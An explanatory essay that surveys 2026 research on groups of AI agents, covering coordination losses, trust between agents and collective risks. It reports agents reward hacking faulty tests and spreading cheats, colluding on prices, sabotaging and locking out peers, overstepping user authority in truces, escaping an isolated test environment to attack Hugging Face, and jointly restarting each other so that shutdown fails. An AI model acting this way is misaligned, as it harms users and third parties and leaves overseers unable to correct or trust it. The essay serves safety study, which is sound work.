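*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well agents do with and without a handoff, which records of failed runs can't show. It used 32 kinds of puzzle, including routes through a grid and assignments with constraints. Either one agent received the whole puzzle, or two copies of the same model each received part of it, too little to solve it alone, and exchanged messages. The lone agent also had a chance to review its answer, so that the pair wouldn't gain just from having more turns. The difference between the two scores is how much performance fell when the information was split.

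Across 11 models, the more capable ones lost less of their score when the information was split between two agents. The weakest lost about half, while two copies of GPT-5 still averaged 0.93 out of 1. Every model lost the most on spatial puzzles, where two agents may describe the same square differently, for example by counting from opposite corners. GPT-5 paired with the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano scored between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on which model started, compared with 0.35 for two copies of GPT-4.1 nano.

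Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four omissions in the conversation:

1. An agent stated something that was in neither part of the puzzle.
2. Neither agent asked the other for a specific fact.
3. Nobody put the facts from both parts together before deciding.
4. The agent that received the proposed answer accepted it without working it out again.

Adding four instructions to the prompt, one against each omission, recovered about 38% of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Without the instruction to work out the answer again, the recovery fell to about 10%, and without the instruction to ask questions it fell to about 18%. These results suggest that both instructions matter. Asking questions brings in missing information, and working out the answer again makes better use of what an agent already has. The margins are wide, and puzzles with a single correct answer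 are easier to check than most office work. Most of the loss remained even with all four instructions, which suggests that prompts alone won't remove it.

### When the shared facts mislead

In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, an agent could see that its information was incomplete. A group is more likely to go wrong when the facts everyone shares seem sufficient but point to the wrong answer, which psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose four people are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of Anna, and each also knows a different point in favour of Ben. If the points are equally important, each person's information favours Anna by three points to one, even though the group's combined information favours Ben by four to three.

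Anthropic reported a test of this kind in August 2026. Groups of four agents discussed decisions about hiring, investments or property, and then voted between two options. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of cases, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other Claude models. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. Each model took part in 400 discussions, so the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is too large to be due to chance.

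Most of the groups would have done better by tossing a coin, which would have been right half the time, than by discussing the choice. Voting can correct occasional slips on a single step, but here the voters shared the same misleading evidence and tended to make the same mistake. For the group to choose correctly, an agent has to recognise that its private fact matters and mention it, and the others have to give it enough weight to change their minds. Anthropic notes that groups of people fail in the same two ways. They keep returning to what everyone already knows, and whoever holds the missing fact either doesn't mention it or drops it once the group seems to agree. In one of the prediction-market cases in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent held the correct view but gave it up when the others criticised it.

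### Why more trust or less trust is not enough

A companion test shows the danger of concluding from these results that agents should trust each other more, especially when one of them disagrees with the rest. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scripted sources. One source lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decisions. The agent received no warning that any source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

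As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic compared the models with a simple rule that averages all the reports, however often a source has contradicted the others, and another that ignores a source once two others have contradicted it. Newer models generally made better use of the contradictions, which shows that an agent can learn whom to trust from the reports if they overlap enough.

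An agent that gave every unusual report more weight would do better in the hiring discussion and worse with the lying source. Giving such reports less weight would have the opposite effects. A simple calculation shows why no single level of trust works for both. Suppose that everything else an agent knows puts the odds of a claim at 1 to 3, and that a source is right about such claims with probability r. After the source supports the claim, the odds become

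(1/3) × r / (1 − r)

The claim is now about 86% likely to be true if the source is right 95% of the time, but only 33% likely if the source is right 60% of the time. An agent that assumed the average reliability of 77.5% for both sources would arrive at 53% either way, trusting the good source too little and the bad one too much.

The agent therefore needs to judge each source separately and know what the other sources could have seen. In the hiring discussion, nobody else has any information about the fact about Ben, so their silence is no evidence against it. In the test with the lying source, other sources have looked at the same part of the world and report something different, which is evidence against the lying source's claim. Short reports often omit what the reporting agent had access to, so it would help if each report listed the records that agent had examined and where to find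 them. The receiver could then check a surprising claim before deciding how far to trust the agent that made it.

Human institutions have developed ways to deal with claims that can't be checked against a record. Anthropic cites markets, where a reputation for dishonesty is damaging, and courts, which give less weight to testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but can still protect a lone witness. Agents that meet for a single task have no reputation to lose and no memory of each other. According to Anthropic, all the models it tested understand in the abstract that sources can have motives and that a consensus can be wrong, but they don't reliably act on this unless something prompts them to.

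## Risks that appear only in groups of agents

Trusting the wrong source makes a group of agents less accurate. A more serious possibility is that a group breaks rules or causes harm even though every agent in it has tested as safe. Suppose the company with 400 invoices has run its invoicing agent 1,000 times without seeing it break a rule, and now wants to use 100 copies. To conclude from those tests that the group is safe, the company needs three premises:

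1. Agents behave in company as they do alone.
2. Their failures are independent of each other.
3. Their combined actions stay within what the company tested.

Even if all three premises hold, more agents will produce more failures. A thousand test runs without a violation show only that, with 95% confidence, the agent breaks a rule in less than about 0.3% of runs. At that rate, 100 copies doing ten jobs each would break a rule about three times. One agent would eventually produce the same failures, and the company can plan for them. If a premise is false, the group may fail much more often, or in ways that testing a single agent would not reveal.

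Lewis Hammond and colleagues classified such failures in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, they identify three main kinds:

- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. For example, two agents each assume that the other has invoiced a customer, so neither does.
- Conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ. One agent raises customers' credit limits to increase sales, another lowers them to reduce unpaid bills, and each keeps undoing the other's changes.
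- Collusion is cooperation that harms others. For example, the pricing agents of two rival shops stop undercutting each other.

Better coordination reduces miscoordination but can make collusion easier.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the first premise in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent submitted correct code that failed the faulty test, or reported the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. Exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score is called reward hacking.

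Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. The file labelled each submission accepted if it had passed the tests and rejected if it hadn't. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of the cheating came from the team instructions rather than the example of teammates. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence. A single-agent test with the team's instructions could therefore have caught this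 part of the problem.

An accepted cheat could influence other agents by showing that cheating is tolerated or by showing how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code in the file stayed the same. But even a rejected cheat gave other agents a working example. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. A system that catches a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore still spread the method.

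Warnings from honest agents helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. When the cheat in the file had no label, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate posted a warning in the team chat. When the file marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would also give honest agents time to object.

The tendency to cheat could carry over to a new problem, but mainly within one conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on the next problem, where the file was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty file the first time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively, so a fresh context removed most of the effect. A fresh context also helps agents avoid repeating their own errors.

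### A network of 256 agents

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those with none. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. The share reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

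The planted cheater can't have caused most of the initial 11%. Each network had 191 agents that weren't planted, so 11% is about 21 agents, and the cheater had only six neighbours. Seeing honest teammates fail may be another cause. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none of those with an empty file did. The problem also mattered, since no agent cheated on the second one. Some problems make both an agent and its neighbours more likely to cheat, so the gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates the effect of copying. Vaid's experiments with altered labels are better evidence of cause, because only the label changed.

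Whether a cheat spreads or dies out depends on how often agents copy it. If a cheater has k neighbours and each copies it with probability c, it produces about

k × c

new cheaters. With six neighbours, cheating spreads if c is above one in six. Suppose one model copies a neighbour's cheat 10% of the time and another does so 25% of the time. Tested one agent at a time, the models differ by 15 percentage points. In the network, each cheater leads to an average of 0.6 new ones with the first model, so the cheating fades, and to 1.5 with the second, so it grows. The formula is only a rough guide, since neighbours overlap and agents may cheat without copying anyone.

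The strongest reason not to generalize from Vaid's results is that one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one accepted. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline figures mostly reflect that model's behavior. The ranking of models may also change with the task. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5.

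Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but cheating can also start on its own. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One of them found a way to make an unproven statement trivially true without the checker detecting it. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found the false proofs. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems. Vaid mentions a similar study in which agents reported a cheat to the others but had no way to stop it.

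### Less careful in a team

A team can also behave worse than a single agent without any bad example to copy. Anthropic found that teams of agents in simulated consulting and software companies produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. The comparison covered 12 tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026).

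Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause using two software tasks and ten consulting proposals. One software task was a system for triaging patients with possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and when a problem appeared, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job.

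The gap between team and single agent showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Claude Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. Having the agents criticise each other's work or discuss it in a group chat didn't reliably help. Giving one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole system did restore the single agent's behaviour, as did having a coordinator publish a document of safety requirements. Both measures made explicit a responsibility that a single agent would have had automatically.

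### Copies that fail together

The second premise can fail even if agents never communicate, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

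In another experiment, a similar habit led agents to overwhelm a shared queue. They had to get jobs through it, but its capacity was limited and they had no other way to coordinate. They quickly wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second, which might seem merely persistent if one agent had the queue to itself. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. About 22 such programs could send that many requests in an hour.

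Testing agents one at a time can measure how often they fail on average, but not how often they fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of making a certain mistake on any given day, so an average of ten make it each day. If the mistakes are independent, the number will be between 4 and 16 on more than 95% of days. If the agents always choose alike, none of them makes the mistake on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 make it on the other day. A company that can correct 20 mistakes a day will cope easily if the mistakes are independent, but it will be overwhelmed on a day when all the agents make the same one.

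Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and run on different models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. A company can add variety by using several models, but many will prefer to run all their agents on whichever model works best. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that at least the agents that monitor others should run on a different model from the ones they monitor, preferably from a different family, since a copy might fail in the same situation.

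Interaction can also create a preference that no agent shows by itself. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents met in pairs and earned a reward for choosing the same name as their partner. The population settled on a shared name without central instruction. In some cases it strongly favoured one name even though the agents had shown no such preference when tested individually. A preference like this would matter if the agents were shortlisting job applicants, and a company could miss it by testing only single agents.

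### Prices that no agent set alone

The third premise concerns actions that are acceptable separately but harmful together. Baronchelli gives an example from 2011, when two Amazon booksellers used pricing programs that tracked each other's prices. The listed price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, eventually reached nearly $23.7 million.

The mechanism takes very little. Suppose one seller always charges a times the other's price, and the second always charges b times the first's. After both have updated, each price has changed by a factor of

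a × b

With a = 1.3 and b = 0.99, the factor is 1.287, and a price of $30 passes $23.7 million after 54 rounds. The price keeps rising only when the two programs respond to each other, so each seller could have tested its program against a rival with a fixed price and seen a sensible result every time.

Anthropic found collusion in a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, each aiming to maximise its own profit. In theory, customers go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still colluded after Anthropic removed every direct channel, by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public board.

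A simple calculation shows why collusion doesn't require messages. Suppose n sellers together earn M per round at a high price and share it equally. A seller that undercuts the others can take nearly all of M once, but if they respond by cutting their prices to cost, it earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high for R rounds earns

R × M / n

which is more than M whenever R is greater than n. With eight sellers, holding the high price pays if the game will last more than eight rounds and the others also hold it. A public list of prices is enough for each seller to see whether they do.

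The agents colluded because Anthropic told them to maximise profit and colluding was profitable, but an owner who gives the same instruction may not expect or want a cartel. An agent's messages can reveal an agreement on minimum prices, so a test with one simulated rival could catch it. Price matching is harder to police, because a shop may legitimately match a competitor's price. Baronchelli cites earlier studies in which simple learning programs and language-model agents also raised prices without communicating. Small changes to harmless-looking instructions affected how far the language-model agents raised prices, so a company can't assume that a test with one wording covers another.

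### Three agents, three languages

Anthropic tested incompatible goals by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Over four hours, all the models tested came to assume that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own, and some locked the others out of the machine.

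Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model and classified how each run ended. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others and then restored their access. In successful runs, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide. The result is strong evidence that models can learn to end this kind of conflict.

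A conflict between agents can cause harm even if they end it well. An agent that locks out other agents before agreeing to a truce may interrupt a service that customers depend on, and Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action faster. Some truces also went beyond what the users had authorised. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. The users might have accepted a fair contest, but the agents didn't ask them. One agent also privately looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

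### Agents for different people

The conflict in Anthropic's test was unusually direct. People who share an office calendar or a computing budget have goals that partly overlap and partly compete, and their agents will face the same mixture. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in four environments. In each, it compared a single agent serving everyone with a team of agents, one for each person, that could message each other.

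The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows show the value of completed work as a share of the best possible result. The clinic scores show how often the clinic both gave an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the patient who had to move.

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent each | Effect of a fix on the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | Did better than the single agent with 4 or 8 users |
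| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |
| Group food order or booking | Honoured a user's request about twice as often as the team | | Recovered 73.1% of failed runs, compared with 45.5% on a plain rerun |

Team size mattered most for the computing budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10%. The budget was too small to cover every job, and no agent was responsible for deciding which jobs came first. A leader told to rank jobs by value made that decision, but the largest teams still didn't match the single agent.

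GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually finished more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it. Scoring the group as a whole would therefore reward behaviour that the affected users would probably object to.

In the clinic, agents often had the information they needed and still didn't act on it. When the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all of them by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed. Opus 5 agents often gave the patient a later appointment instead of moving a routine appointment to make room. Most of the problem went away when agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The single agent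 ran without these instructions, so its score might also have improved with them.

Group orders failed largely because of timing. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent a message about the user's request, but the message was in its context only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues prevented many of these failures by blocking the order until the agent had read its messages. Letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference, although having a leader had been the best remedy for the computing budget problem.

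Part of the team's disadvantage comes from splitting information between agents, which causes problems even when their goals are identical. Using a single agent for everyone isn't always possible. Two companies negotiating a contract wouldn't share one, and in a public booking system nobody may have the authority to appoint a leader. The fixes are still useful evidence because they changed the instructions, roles or software around the agents, not the models.

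### Five old problems

Economists and political scientists have studied similar failures among people for a long time. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026), published on 9 December, applies that work to agents. It covers five types of collective failure, four of which Anthropic has seen in its own systems, where teams range from a few agents to thousands:

- In a tragedy of the commons, each member takes what it can from a shared resource until little is left for anyone. The flooded job queue is a close match.
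- Rule proliferation is the growth of rules to the point where they get in the way.
- In a coordination failure, members would all benefit from acting together but don't manage it.
- In an information cascade, members follow earlier choices instead of their own evidence, so one early mistake can mislead the rest.
- Free riding means leaving others to do work that benefits everyone.

None of these risks requires a badly behaved agent. Suppose ten agents share a service that slows down with use. An extra request gives its sender one unit of benefit, but the delay it causes takes 0.3 units from every agent, including the sender. The sender gains 0.7 units overall, while the group loses two. If all ten agents send an extra request, each gains one unit and loses three. Making each agent more intelligent doesn't by itself change these numbers, but charging for requests or limiting them does.

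Anthropic recreated the failures under controlled conditions and tested remedies from human institutions, such as different rules, procedures and incentives. It is optimistic that some will help, at least in the short run. Agents differ from people in ways that could make a remedy work better or worse. For instance, a penalty may not deter an agent that starts each job with a fresh context.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

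An incident in 2026 showed that agents can coordinate without permission outside experiments designed to study such coordination. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks in an environment it intended to isolate. The agents got out and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They communicated through an unauthorised message board. EconoTimes reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board and roughly 700 took part in the later attack.

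The extent to which the group caused the attack is disputed. Anderson notes that some agents justified continuing by saying that their peers were doing the same, and that others used discoveries shared on the board. On this account, the group weakened the agents' restraint and made them more capable. But Anderson adds that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat on its task. In that case, the board mostly brought together agents that were already misbehaving. This could also explain why, as of August 2026, there was no public evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

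Training may also have contributed. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents made them more willing to defer to other agents. The test conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had turned off some monitoring and weakened the models' usual tendency to refuse cyberattacks. In *AI*, an August post, Baronchelli therefore considers it a mistake to treat the incident as proof of every claim about swarms.

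These explanations are compatible, and the incident alone can't show how much each contributed. Replaying it with the same models, with and without the message board, would help separate the group's influence from what the agents would have done anyway. But the incident already shows that agents won't necessarily work separately just because their designers meant them to.

People can also deliberately split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, as a hacking group did in a 2025 espionage campaign when it divided the work among Claude subagents.

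### Faulty members or a faulty group

Some of this evidence supports the view that group failures are individual faults repeated many times. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't copy cheats in Vaid's experiments, and Mythos 5 settled nearly all its conflicts, so a better model can remove at least some group failures. Anderson also describes a simulated market of competing businesses run by agents, in which Claude lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to particular kinds of training, and it disappeared when the company trained Opus 4.8 without them.

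The case also shows a difficulty with relying on better models. Some of the training that Anthropic blamed was meant to make Claude resist hostile agents, so protecting against one group risk seems to have increased another. Anderson expects similar trade-offs as companies train more agents together. Training agents to cooperate could encourage them to collude, and training them to compete could make them exploit each other.

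The opposing view is that well-behaved agents can still form a badly behaved group. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that agents sharing finite resources need institutions as well as good individual behaviour. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept correction can resist it as a group. Suppose two agents each stop when told to, but each also restarts the other if it has stopped. Either would pass a shutdown test alone, but together they stay off only if someone stops both at once.

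A failure needs a group test if a recording of the other agents would not be enough to reproduce it. Copying a cheat does not need one, since in many of Vaid's experiments a single live agent read a file that Vaid had prepared. Developers can check for it with little extra work by adding such a file to their usual tests, and can try to train it away in each model. Reproducing the runaway book price or the flooded queue requires running the group, because the first needs two programs responding to each other and the second needs many agents making requests at once.

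Testing groups of agents takes a lot of compute. One pass through the 74 scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues plan to release takes about 3.4 billion tokens with a team of Opus 5 agents. Few developers appear to run such tests routinely. In August 2026, Anderson knew of only two kinds of multi-agent test in the documents that companies publish about new models, namely the simulated market and some basic tests of Opus 5's abilities. A sensible order is to test single agents with prepared messages and files first, then small groups, and to keep the largest runs for arrangements that will go into use.

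Rules for the group can also protect against faults that no test has found. A limit on requests per agent would have protected the job queue regardless of why the agents were flooding it. Requiring an agent to read its messages before placing an order works for any model. However, a limit strict enough to stop a flood may also delay urgent work, and each rule deals only with the failures its designer had in mind.

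A company can set rules for its own agents and check whether they follow them, but it is less clear who should do this when agents from different companies interact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries. Baronchelli worries that large platforms will govern their own agents tightly while nobody has the power to settle disputes between platforms. If several shops' agents learn to match prices and a customer pays too much as a result, each shop may still be able to show that its own agent behaved properly.
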